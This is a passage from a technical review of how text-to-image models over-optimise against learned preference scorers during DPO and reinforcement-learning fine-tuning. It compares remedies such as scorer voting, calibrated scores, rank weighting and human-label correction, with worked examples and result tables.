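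If an image model tuned on PickScore's labels peaks early and then gets worse, the cause may be the labels or too many steps of DPO. Training on human labels for the same images, for the same number of steps, would help to distinguish the two.

### How much a scorer's training data can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far one should optimise against a reward model that learned from M comparisons. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

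√(min(log M, K))

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

Each half of the formula comes from a separate limit. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a model within divergence K of the base model can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The second limit is on that information, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N independent normal values is only about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons hold no more information to guide further movement from the base model.

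The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so comparing two of them gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise, and the experiments tested whether the formula still holds when they do. A model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true rewards, and smaller models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, the peak gain followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992. A fit to log M was almost as good, at 0.990, while fits to M and √M were far worse, at 0.571 and 0.803. This is strong evidence that the gain grows slowly, but weaker evidence that it follows √(log M) in particular.

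√(log M) grows slowly with the number of comparisons M, so raising it even modestly takes much more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%. PickScore was trained on about four times as many comparisons as ImageReward, which makes √(log M) 6% higher.

M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, so it doesn't grow when the scorer labels more pairs. If ImageReward labeled another million image pairs, the image model would get more examples of how ImageReward ranks images, but no new information about what people like. Applying this to images is an extrapolation, because Aouad and colleagues tested only language models. They selected or reweighted existing responses, and left human preferences and training the model to future work.

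### What happens to image models over time

The most detailed measurements over training time come from reinforcement learning and related methods, which keep using the scorer during training, rather than from training on fixed pairs. *MEND* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in several runs, including single-scorer runs of 200 updates. Its method generates a group of images for each prompt and leaves the high-scoring ones unchanged. It tries small changes to each of the others in the direction that raises the score fastest, and accepts a change only if the gain in score outweighs the size of the change. The model then learns to produce the changed images.

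The table tracks two runs, one rewarded by PickScore and the other by LAION Aesthetic. Variety is the average DreamSim distance between images for the same prompt. The second row comes from another of the team's tests on the same prompts and shows the untuned model with guidance, the sampling setting that most users would have switched on.

| Model | Updates | PickScore | HPSv3 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Aesthetic | Variety |
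|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0 | 20.62 | −6.58 | −0.49 | 0.239 | 5.16 | 0.568 |
| Untuned, with guidance | 0 | 22.39 | 2.85 | 0.87 | 0.284 | 5.43 | 0.321 |
| PickScore reward | 50 | 23.15 | 2.93 | 0.81 | 0.262 | 6.15 | 0.271 |
| PickScore reward | 100 | 23.47 | 3.02 | 0.95 | 0.265 | 6.21 | 0.252 |
| PickScore reward | 200 | 23.78 | 3.34 | 1.04 | 0.270 | 6.22 | 0.238 |
| Aesthetic reward | 50 | 19.90 | −5.90 | −0.84 | 0.155 | 8.84 | 0.200 |
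| Aesthetic reward | 100 | 18.91 | −6.28 | −1.27 | 0.123 | 9.35 | 0.198 |
| Aesthetic reward | 200 | 18.43 | −6.71 | −1.56 | 0.099 | 9.66 | 0.192 |

The PickScore run contradicts a simple reading of Goodhart's law. After 200 updates, every score in the table was higher than at the start, including CLIPScore. Only variety fell, from 0.568 to 0.238.

Both changes look smaller when the tuned model is compared with the guided model. Without guidance, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium makes poor images that match their prompts loosely, so almost any sensible training would improve them. Guidance alone raises CLIPScore to 0.284, higher than the tuned model ever reached, and reduces variety to 0.321. The tuned model still scores higher than the guided model on the four preference and aesthetic measures. About 90% of its loss of variety came in the first 50 updates, so stopping at 100 instead of 200 would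 have preserved little variety.

Under the Aesthetic reward, the Aesthetic score rose from 5.2 to 9.7 while CLIPScore fell to 0.099, so the images had largely stopped matching their prompts. LAION Aesthetic doesn't take the prompt as input, so the reward didn't penalize the mismatch. PickScore, ImageReward and CLIPScore were already below their starting values at update 50. Only HPSv3 rose before falling, from −6.58 to −5.90 and then to −6.71. If the other three peaked, they did so before the first measurement.

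Longer training also lowered some scores from preference scorers not used in training. In a second PickScore run, the HPSv3 score peaked at update 60 while PickScore kept rising. When the team extended a run rewarded by HPSv2.1 from 100 to 200 updates, the HPSv2.1 score rose further and the HPSv3 score fell, although the two scorers belong to the same family.

Saini and colleagues also tuned the model on ImageReward for 100 updates. With guidance on for both the original and tuned models, CLIPScore barely changed, from 0.283 to 0.284, and PickScore rose from 22.35 to 22.41. Variety fell from 0.325 to 0.142. The CLIPScore result falls between those of the SD-Turbo run, where tuning on ImageReward lowered CLIP similarity, and the inpainting runs, where ImageReward's labels raised CLIPScore slightly.

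A short training run may show no sign of overfitting. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a scorer called DiNa-LRM from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It scores the compressed version of an image, so using it in training takes little compute. They tuned the same image model for 150 steps by passing the scorer's gradient into the model, with PickScore as a held-out check, and both scores rose throughout. However, they report that long training could add unrequested objects or let the style drift. They suspect that a scorer working from compressed images may miss some faults visible in the pixels.

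*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* follows training of the Janus-Pro model for much longer, about 3,000 steps. With HPS as the reward, HPS and LAION Aesthetic rose while measures of composition and prompt-matching fell, and the metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. With an object detector as the reward, detection improved, but the preference and aesthetic scores fell and the images became simple pictures of the requested objects. PickScore and VQAScore did not rise steadily under any of the rewards.

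Structural faults, such as duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets, also appeared with every reward. The team tested whether scorers rate faulty images lower, using 202 pairs of images for the same prompt in which only one image had such faults. ImageReward scored the image without faults higher in 68% of pairs, counting ties as half. HPS did so in 53%, which is within the range of guessing, and LAION Aesthetic in 42%.

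These percentages also matter for fixed pairs, because they describe the scorers and don't depend on training. If HPS labels the pairs, its labels carry almost no information about warped objects, so the image model learns little about avoiding them. Labels from LAION Aesthetic would push the model slightly towards the faulty images. Labels from ImageReward would push it away from them, though many of the labels would be wrong.

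One result from the same experiments complicates the diagnosis of reward hacking. On WISE, a separate benchmark, the model trained on HPS scored higher than the untuned model for consistency with the prompt (0.296 against 0.242), realism (0.452 against 0.355) and aesthetic quality (0.612 against 0.379). Training on an imperfect scorer had introduced new faults but also raised the benchmark scores, though the model may have been better at an earlier point in training.

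### What a KL penalty can and can't do

The usual defence against over-optimisation is a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model. In the gloss example, the ideal tuned model has λ = 1/beta, so a beta of 0.5 gives λ = 2, where true value is highest. A beta of 0.25 gives λ = 4, where the whole gain in true value is lost. The penalty works if the developer knows the right beta, and finding it requires some measure of true value.

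Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like early stopping. At any given distance from the initial model, the gold score was the same with or without it. Penalised runs scored higher on the small reward model at the same distance, which only widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes something similar in image models. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but at similar rewards, images from penalised and unpenalised runs had similar faults. Preference rewards led to recurring styles and colours, and a reward for getting the requested objects right led to missing backgrounds. The account is qualitative, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from the penalty.

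A fair comparison therefore has to match runs by score rather than by number of steps. In the reinforcement learning runs on PickScore, a KL penalty preserved some variety, but the runs weren't matched by score. The penalised model had the lower PickScore, so part of the variety it kept may reflect less optimisation.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced this way of comparing image models in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. They plotted scores from a held-out scorer against scores from the one used in training, so that fast and slow methods could share a graph, and took a falling or slowly rising curve as a sign of over-optimisation. Their method, TDPO, gave rewards for intermediate denoising steps, and a variant regularly reset the active neurons in the network that estimated those rewards. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 tuned for LAION Aesthetic, the resets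 preserved ImageReward scores better than a KL penalty did. The graph has proved more useful here than their training method because it applies to any method, including DPO.

With fixed pairs, a KL penalty may help even less. Because a scorer always labels a given pair the same way, the number of training steps affects where the model ends up more than beta does.

### How far the analogy holds for fixed pairs

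Fixed pairs limit how much a model can gain from a scorer's mistakes, because the new images it makes during training are never scored. In the gloss example, the glossiest of 16 base-model images has an average gloss of about 1.8, close to the ideal of 2, and an average true value of about 0.9. A model that learned to imitate the preferred images would therefore not become too glossy. But DPO trains on the contrast between two images, and every pair trains the model toward more gloss. The data contain almost no images glossy enough to counter this, so a model trained for too long can make images glossier than any it learned from.

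The larger problem with the analogy is that image researchers have no gold score. Gao and colleagues could measure the fall in true quality because they had defined it as the output of one particular model. Image researchers have FID, CLIPScore and several learned scorers, all of which are themselves proxies for human judgement.

Suppose that a held-out scorer in the gloss example penalises gloss more than people do, with m = g − 0.5g². Its average score peaks at λ = 1 and then falls. Between λ = 1 and λ = 2, the labelling score rises and the held-out score falls, but the images get better. At λ = 2, where true value peaks, the held-out score is back at its starting level. An evaluator who had only these two scores would take this for Goodhart's law and stop training too early. If the held-out scorer instead penalised gloss too little, with m = g − 0.1g², its average would keep rising until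 λ = 5, even though the images get worse after λ = 2.

A fall in CLIPScore or a rise in FID is therefore a reason to look at the images and ask people about them, but it doesn't show where true quality peaked. The single-scorer grids don't show this either. Most of them compare one finished model per scorer with the untuned model, and two points aren't enough to tell whether quality rose to a peak before falling or fell from the start.

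The formulas need to be tested on scorer-labelled image pairs before they are applied to them. The test could follow Gao and colleagues' experiment. A strong scorer such as HPSv3 would label a set of image pairs in place of people, and smaller scorers would be trained on those labels. Each small scorer would then label new pairs for DPO, with checkpoints saved throughout training. Plotting HPSv3's score against the small scorer's would show whether HPSv3's score peaks and whether the peak comes later for better scorers. A second set of runs on pairs labelled by HPSv3 would show how much of any decline comes from DPO itself. People would still have to judge the images around the peak, because HPSv3 also makes errors.

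## Labelling with several scorers, calibrated scores or human checks

Researchers have tried to limit overfitting by changing the labels, the training loss or the image pairs. Which change helps depends on the kind of error the scorer makes.

### Majority voting

BalancedDPO, proposed by Tamboli and colleagues, labels each stored pair by a vote among HPS, CLIP, PickScore and LAION Aesthetic. Each scorer's label of +1 or −1 counts as one vote, and DPO trains on the sign of the total. A vote records only which image scored higher, so a scorer with a wide numerical range has no more influence than the others.

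Majority voting works well when scorers make mistakes independently. Suppose three such scorers each label 70% of pairs correctly. The majority is right if all three are right (0.7³, or 34.3%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%), so accuracy rises to 78.4%. With five such scorers, it would reach 83.7%.

Shared errors differ from independent ones. Suppose all three scorers overrate strong colours, and this makes them all choose the worse image on 20% of pairs. On the other pairs, their mistakes are independent and each scorer is right 87.5% of the time, so each is again 70% accurate overall.

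| Share of all pairs | One scorer | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled correctly | 70% | 76.6% |
| Labelled wrongly because of colour | 20% | 20% |
| Labelled wrongly for unrelated reasons | 10% | 3.4% |

The vote is more accurate than one scorer, but colour accounts for 85% of its mistakes, compared with 67% of the single scorer's. The colour mistakes are the ones an image model can learn from. BalancedDPO is exposed to this problem because all four of its scorers are built on CLIP.

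Tamboli and colleagues compared voting with other ways of combining the four scorers. These are win rates against untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Labels | HPS | CLIP similarity | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.71% | 57.24% | 56.23% | 52.86% |
| One scorer, drawn at random at each step | 83.83% | 56.22% | 49.15% | 38.04% |
| Sum of raw scores | 69.70% | 31.65% | 53.54% | 53.54% |
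| Sum of normalised scores | 84.28% | 42.54% | 60.29% | 62.23% |
| Majority vote | 85.19% | 78.45% | 64.31% | 69.36% |
| Majority vote, fixed reference model | 62.96% | 60.94% | 47.14% | 53.87% |

Summing the raw scores probably failed because the Aesthetic score determined most of the labels. A gap of 0.3 between two images is small on the Aesthetic scale but more than twenty times the standard deviation of HPS. CLIP similarity collapsed much as it did under Aesthetic labels alone, which fits this explanation.

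Normalising each score before adding should fix the difference in scale, but the result for that run is hard to trust. On CLIP similarity, the model lost to the untuned model but beat the model trained on human labels in 60.49% of comparisons, even though the model trained on human labels had beaten the untuned one. Its win rates, unlike the others in the table, also aren't multiples of 1/297, so the team may have tested it on different prompts. The advantage of voting over normalised sums is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

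The last row is a bigger problem for voting. The full method also uses the moving reference model, updated every 100 steps. With a fixed reference, the vote did worse than human labels on HPS and PickScore, and it didn't raise PickScore. The moving reference with a single set of labels didn't raise PickScore either. Only the combination raised all four scores. Tamboli and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that the moving reference leads to overfitting with one narrow signal and to steady progress with several.

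The full method's gains carried over to other base models. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, it won between 58% and 64% of comparisons on every score, while training on human labels lowered the Aesthetic win rate to 44.34%. On SDXL, voting reached win rates of 98% on HPS and 88% on CLIP similarity, but only 44% on Aesthetic, even though the vote included the Aesthetic scorer. The same four scorers labelled the pairs and evaluated the models throughout, so none of these figures comes from a held-out scorer.

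A panel of four scorers can also tie. The votes then add up to zero, so the label is zero, the loss is constant, and the model learns nothing from that pair. The same happens when two scorers cast opposite votes. Voting therefore doesn't help in the example Tamboli and colleagues use to argue for it, in which two scorers disagree and adding their losses cancels the updates. Using an odd number of scorers would prevent ties.

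### Rankings from five scorers

Majority votes can contradict one another when a prompt has more than two images. If three scorers rank three images as ABC, BCA and CAB, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no single score could produce.

Karthik and colleagues avoid this by counting wins. Their method, RankDPO, uses four images per prompt and five scorers: HPSv2.1, MPS, PickScore, VQAScore and ImageReward. Each scorer compares each image with the other three, so an image can win at most 15 comparisons. Its share of wins, φ, determines its rank τ, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). In the example with three images, every image would get a φ of 0.5.

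The loss then applies DPO to all six pairs, with a weight on each:

weight = |2^φᵢ − 2^φⱼ| · |1/log(1 + τᵢ) − 1/log(1 + τⱼ)|

The first factor is large when the scorers clearly separate the two images, and the second is large when one of them ranks near the top. If the four images win 12, 9, 6 and 3 comparisons, the pair of best and worst images counts about 13 times as much as the pair of middle images. This weighting restores some of the information that ordinary DPO discards.

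Karthik and colleagues added these parts one at a time on SDXL:

| SDXL model | DSG | VQAScore | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| DPO, HPSv2.1 labels | 78.04 | 86.22 | 0.83 |
| DPO, labels from five scorers | 78.84 | 86.27 | 0.81 |
| DPO with only the first weight | 79.15 | 87.43 | 0.82 |
| RankDPO | 79.26 | 87.52 | 0.81 |

Labelling with five scorers instead of HPSv2.1 alone raised prompt-following on DSG by 0.80 points and slightly lowered visual quality on Q-Align. HPSv2.1 alone provided 3.39 of the 4.19 points gained on DSG. The remaining 0.80 could be noise, because it is less than the 1.01 points that random labels added to the untuned model's score, and the team reports no error estimates.

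The weights had a larger effect on VQAScore, which rose by more than a point. But VQAScore was one of the five labelling scorers, so that rise is partly circular as evidence. GenEval provides stronger evidence because it mostly uses an object detector. RankDPO raised SDXL's GenEval score from 0.55 to 0.61 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's from 0.70 to 0.74. In a user study with 450 prompts, people preferred RankDPO's images to those of untuned SDXL and of SDXL trained on human labels. Neither test includes the model trained on HPSv2.1's labels alone, so the results support the whole recipe but don't isolate the effect of using five scorers.

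### Calibrated scores

Calibrated preference optimisation (CaPO), from Lee and colleagues, changes the target that the scores set for the model. It turns each score into an average win rate against the other images for the same prompt. With N images and a scorer r, the calibrated score of image i is

R(xᵢ) = [1/(N − 1)] · Σ σ(r(xᵢ) − r(xⱼ)), summed over the other images j

Calibrated scores always lie between 0 and 1, which limits the effect of an extreme raw score. For example, if three images have raw scores of 5, 0 and −1, their calibrated scores are 0.995, 0.37 and 0.14. Raising the top raw score from 5 to 20 would increase its calibrated score only to 1.00.

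The loss then asks the model to match the calibrated difference between the two images:

loss = (R(x⁺) − R(x⁻) + β[d(x⁺) − d(x⁻)])²

Here d(x) is the same quantity as in the diffusion version of DPO, without the weights for different noise levels. DPO keeps rewarding a wider margin, while IPO gives every pair the same finite target. CaPO's target ranges from close to zero for a near tie to close to one for a clear difference.

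With a single scorer, this calibration can't correct a wrong label. It always keeps the 16 images in the same order, so the best and worst stay the same. Any benefit must come from how strongly each pair affects training.

VILA's labels provide a good test, because DPO had overfitted to them on SDXL:

| Loss, VILA labels | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.6% | 46.4% | 81.8% |
| IPO | 53.3% | 48.5% | 76.1% |
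| CaPO | 54.1% | 49.6% | 83.1% |

With VILA as the labelling scorer, CaPO avoided most of DPO's drop in VQAScore and still gained more than DPO on VILA. So some of that drop came from DPO's loss function rather than from VILA's scores. But VQAScore only reached about the untuned model's level, and rescaling VILA's scores cannot add information about whether an image matches the prompt. CaPO also beat DPO on all three measures, by 0.4 to 3.2 points, when MPS or VQAScore was the labelling scorer.

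### Pairs from the Pareto frontiers

With several scorers, Lee and colleagues also choose the pairs differently. One image dominates another if its calibrated scores are at least as high on every scorer. Images that no other image dominates form the upper Pareto frontier, and images that don't dominate any other image form the lower one. After removing images in both frontiers, they draw the preferred image from the upper frontier and the rejected image from the lower one. The target in the loss is the difference between the two images' average calibrated scores.

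Suppose that four images have these calibrated scores for appearance and prompt-matching: A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.6, 0.7), D (0.1, 0.6) and E (0.3, 0.1). A and B form the upper frontier, and D and E form the lower one. Choosing the highest and lowest totals would always pair B with E. Frontier selection also uses A, which has the highest appearance score.

A drawback of that variety is that the preferred image can be the worse match for the prompt, as A would be if the procedure paired it with D (0.2 against 0.6). CaPO's loss softens this by setting a small target for the pair, since A's average is only 0.2 higher than D's, whereas DPO would treat A as simply better.

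The average scores on SDXL show the effect of the loss separately from the effect of the selection. In the summed runs, the team added the calibrated scores and selected the images with the highest and lowest totals.

| Loss and selection | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.953 |
| DPO, summed scores | 11.48 | 0.829 | 6.193 |
| DPO, frontiers | 11.54 | 0.834 | 6.294 |
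| CaPO, summed scores | 11.62 | 0.834 | 6.258 |
| CaPO, frontiers | 11.66 | 0.839 | 6.340 |

Both changes improved every score. Most of the improvement in MPS came from the loss, and most of the improvement in VILA came from the frontiers. But all three scorers were also used to choose the pairs, so the table can't rule out that the model learned to exploit them together.

The improvement was much smaller in human judgements than on VILA or MPS. The full method beat untuned SDXL in 79.2% of comparisons on VILA, 61.2% on MPS and 54.6% on VQAScore. In a user study with 200 prompts and five raters for each pair, people preferred it to untuned SDXL in 54.5% of judgements and to SDXL trained on human labels in 52.0%. They preferred the tuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to the untuned version in 53.5%. The margin of error is about 3 points if the five raters' judgements were independent and up to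 7 if they nearly always agreed, so only the 54.5% result could be clearly different from an even split. GenEval scores also rose, from 0.55 to 0.59 on SDXL and from 0.68 to 0.71 on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which is some further evidence of improvement.

The common scale also depends on how Lee and colleagues convert each scorer's numbers. VILA rates images from 1 to 10, and a gap of 1 becomes a 73% chance that the higher-rated image wins. VQAScore gives a probability, and they convert two scores s and s′ into a chance of s/(s + s′) that the first image wins. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 so become only a 60% chance, although that gap is large for VQAScore. Prompt-matching may therefore count for less than appearance in the average, which would be one reason VILA rose the most.

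### Comparing the prompt with near misses

An earlier method, TextNorm (2024), can change which image wins. Kim and colleagues, the team that built the TIA2 benchmark, score each image against its own prompt and against several prompts that differ slightly in meaning. For "two dogs", these might include "three dogs" and "three cats". If r₀ is the score for the real prompt and r₁ to rₘ are the scores for the others, the new score is

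exp(r₀/T) / [exp(r₀/T) + exp(r₁/T) + … + exp(rₘ/T)]

where T is a constant that sets how strongly differences count.

For two images made from the prompt "six chairs", a scorer might rate each against "six chairs", "five chairs" and "four chairs". It gives the first image 1.2 for all three prompts, and the second 0.8 for "six chairs" and 0.1 for the other two. The first image has the higher raw score for "six chairs", but with T = 1 its new score is 0.33 and the second image's is 0.50. A high score that hardly depends on the number of chairs therefore counts for less. If the scorer can't distinguish five chairs from six in any image, though, the method can't either.

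TextNorm also combines ImageReward with PickScore, and for some prompts subtracts a penalty when the two disagree. On TIA2's counting prompts, this raised AUROC from 0.731 for PickScore alone to 0.807. Across all prompts, using the altered prompts raised PickScore's AUROC from 0.764 to 0.780, and adding the second scorer raised it to 0.822, so most of the gain came from combining scorers. Kim and colleagues tuned the method's settings lightly on the same benchmark, which probably makes these figures a little too high.

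They tested the new score in ordinary fine-tuning on selected images and in reinforcement learning, but not in DPO. In the fine-tuning test, the tuned model won about twice as many human comparisons on prompt-matching as it lost, with similar image quality. In the reinforcement learning test, prompt-matching improved even more, but image quality fell. The team suspects this happened because TIA2's annotators had mainly judged whether images matched their prompts. A scorer corrected for one weakness can therefore still have others that training exploits.

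### Keeping some human labels

No combination of scorers can reveal an error that all of them make. A small set of human labels can, and Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, use such a set to correct a much larger number of machine labels. Write ℓ(z) for the DPO loss on a pair with the label z. Their loss is

mean of ℓ(machine label) over all pairs + mean of [ℓ(human label) − ℓ(machine label)] over the human-labelled pairs

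Suppose the average loss on all pairs is 0.50 with machine labels. On the human-labelled pairs, it is 0.52 with machine labels and 0.60 with human labels. The corrected loss is 0.50 + 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.58.

If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of all pairs, the machine-label loss has the same expected value on both sets. The two machine terms then cancel on average, leaving the expected loss under human labels. This holds however inaccurate the machine labels are, even if all their errors favour strong colours. Accurate machine labels still help because they let the model learn from all the pairs with less random variation.

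The correction has a cost that the average hides. The same loss results from giving each human-labelled pair an adjusted label:

adjusted label = machine label + (N/n) · (human label − machine label)

where N is the number of all pairs and n the number with human labels. If people labelled a quarter of the pairs, N/n is 4. A pair with a human label of 1 and a machine label of 0 then gets an adjusted label of 4. An ordinary DPO loss levels off as the margin widens, but with a label of 4 it keeps falling without limit. A model that trains for long enough could overfit badly to the few pairs on which people and the machine disagree. Pham and colleagues' proof that training converges assumes bounded margins, and their runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 lasted only 1,000 steps.

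They tested the method on 5,000 pairs from FiFA, a filtered collection of human preferences. They kept the human labels for 1,250 pairs and used Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model that reads images and text, to label the other 3,750.

| Training labels | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, HPSv2 | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1,250 human | 21.76 | 27.76 | 22.57 | 28.34 |
| DPO, 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen | 21.71 | 27.39 | 22.61 | 28.71 |
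| DeDPO, 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen | 21.91 | 27.80 | 22.83 | 28.76 |
| DPO, 5,000 human | 21.88 | 27.79 | 22.84 | 28.76 |

With plain DPO, adding Qwen's labels made Stable Diffusion 1.5 slightly worse. With DeDPO's correction, both models did about as well as with four times as many human labels. At five cents a comparison, 1,250 human labels would cost $62.50. The correction doesn't always help. On pairs from HPDv2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached a PickScore of 21.69 with plain DPO and 21.66 with DeDPO.

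Pham and colleagues also checked the machine labels. Qwen agreed with people on about 80% of pairs, but CLIP agreed on only about 50%, no better than guessing. DeDPO should therefore gain almost nothing from CLIP's labels, and on SDXL, adding them to the 1,250 human labels left its PickScore at 22.57. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, it reached 21.90 with CLIP's labels, well above the 21.76 with human labels alone. The information in CLIP's labels can't explain this gain, but the adjusted labels may have acted like a higher learning rate on the human-labelled pairs.

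A further test kept about 1,200 human labels and increased the number of machine-labelled pairs. Plain DPO's PickScore rose from 21.71 to 21.82 with 8,000 such pairs, then fell to 21.70 with 38,000 and 21.69 with 98,000. DeDPO stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 at the sizes the team reports. The decline under plain DPO could come from Qwen's errors, but the human labels also shrank from a quarter of the data to about 1%. Another test kept the human share at a quarter, and plain DPO still rose from 21.71 to 21.79 and then fell to 21.70 as the data grew to 100,000 pairs. The smaller share of human labels therefore doesn't fully explain the decline. The team suspects that the larger sets included noisier pairs from Pick-a-Pic.

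In one comparison, random labelling errors did more harm than systematic ones. When the team replaced Qwen's labels with human labels and flipped 20% at random, plain DPO scored 21.49, compared with 21.71 for Qwen's labels at the same error rate. Perhaps Qwen's errors were mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label does little damage, while the random flips also affected obvious pairs. DeDPO scored 21.72 with the flipped labels, so it helped against both kinds of error.

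None of these experiments used ImageReward or PickScore to label pairs. Pham and colleagues left such scorers out because training them requires a large preference dataset, which they assume a developer doesn't have. The formula would work with any labeller, as long as the labeller wasn't trained on the human labels used for the correction. PickScore, for example, may match the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users unusually often on pairs it was trained on. The correction would then be too small, and PickScore's errors on other pairs would remain.

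### Edited images and written critiques

A preference label doesn't tell the model what is wrong with the rejected image. Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, make pairs in which the difference is more specific:

1. LLaVA-Critic, a model that evaluates images, writes a critique of an image and its match to the prompt.
2. Qwen2.5-VL turns the critique into an instruction for editing the image.
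3. ControlNet, an image generator that takes a picture as a guide, makes the edited version and keeps most of the original.
4. A scorer compares the original with the edited version and labels the better one as preferred.

The last step is necessary because many edits fail. ImageReward scored only about 60% of the edited images higher than the originals. But the step also brings back the problem the critique was meant to solve. If an edit changes five chairs to six, a scorer that can't count will label the pair almost at random.

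Zhao and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pairs from Pick-a-Pic and then on 100,000 pairs of original and edited images. The third and fourth rows use a similar total amount of data:

| Training pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.33 | 0.173 | 5.949 | 0.2622 |
| 100,000, human labels | 20.66 | 0.278 | 6.044 | 0.2650 |
| 200,000, human labels | 20.74 | 0.364 | 6.088 | 0.2657 |
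| 100,000, human labels, then 100,000 edited | 20.75 | 0.440 | 6.113 | 0.2663 |
| 100,000, ImageReward labels | 20.45 | 0.391 | 6.097 | 0.2645 |
| 100,000, ImageReward labels, then 100,000 edited | 20.54 | 0.525 | 6.105 | 0.2660 |

The edited pairs did at least as well as another 100,000 human-labelled pairs, but their clearest advantage was on ImageReward, and the two sets hardly differed on PickScore. If ImageReward also labelled the edited training pairs, as it did in the 60% check, part of that advantage comes from using the same scorer for labelling and evaluation.

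The single-scorer run on fixed pairs in the fifth row improved every reported score. But training on ImageReward's labels raised the ImageReward score more, and PickScore and HPSv2 less, than training on human labels for the same number of pairs. Comparing the run only with the untuned model would not show this trade-off.

### Pairwise judges and penalties in reinforcement learning

*Pref-GRPO* (2025), a remedy from reinforcement learning, replaces separate image scores with a judge that compares the images in a group two at a time. Each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, much like CaPO's calibrated score.

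The method addresses a weakness in GRPO, which divides differences in score by their standard deviation within the group. Scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 therefore produce the same updates as scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, even if the tiny differences are mostly error. A judge that ranks the four images in the same order gives win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which also produce the same updates, so the benefit has to come from better comparisons rather than from win rates alone. *Pref-GRPO* also found that adding a second scorer reduced reward hacking only partly, as one would expect if the two scorers share some errors.

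*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes an October 2026 system that combines three signals. Preference rewards cover general appeal, rubric checks test an image against specific requirements, and a penalty lowers the reward when an image shows signs of reward hacking, such as unrequested text. The penalty targets an error even if every preference scorer rewards it, but someone must first notice the error and build a detector for it.

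Developers could use the same kind of detector on fixed pairs before training, removing every pair in which only the preferred image has the fault. This would keep the model from learning the fault from those labels, but it wouldn't catch a fault that first appears during training, because those pairs would contain no examples of it.
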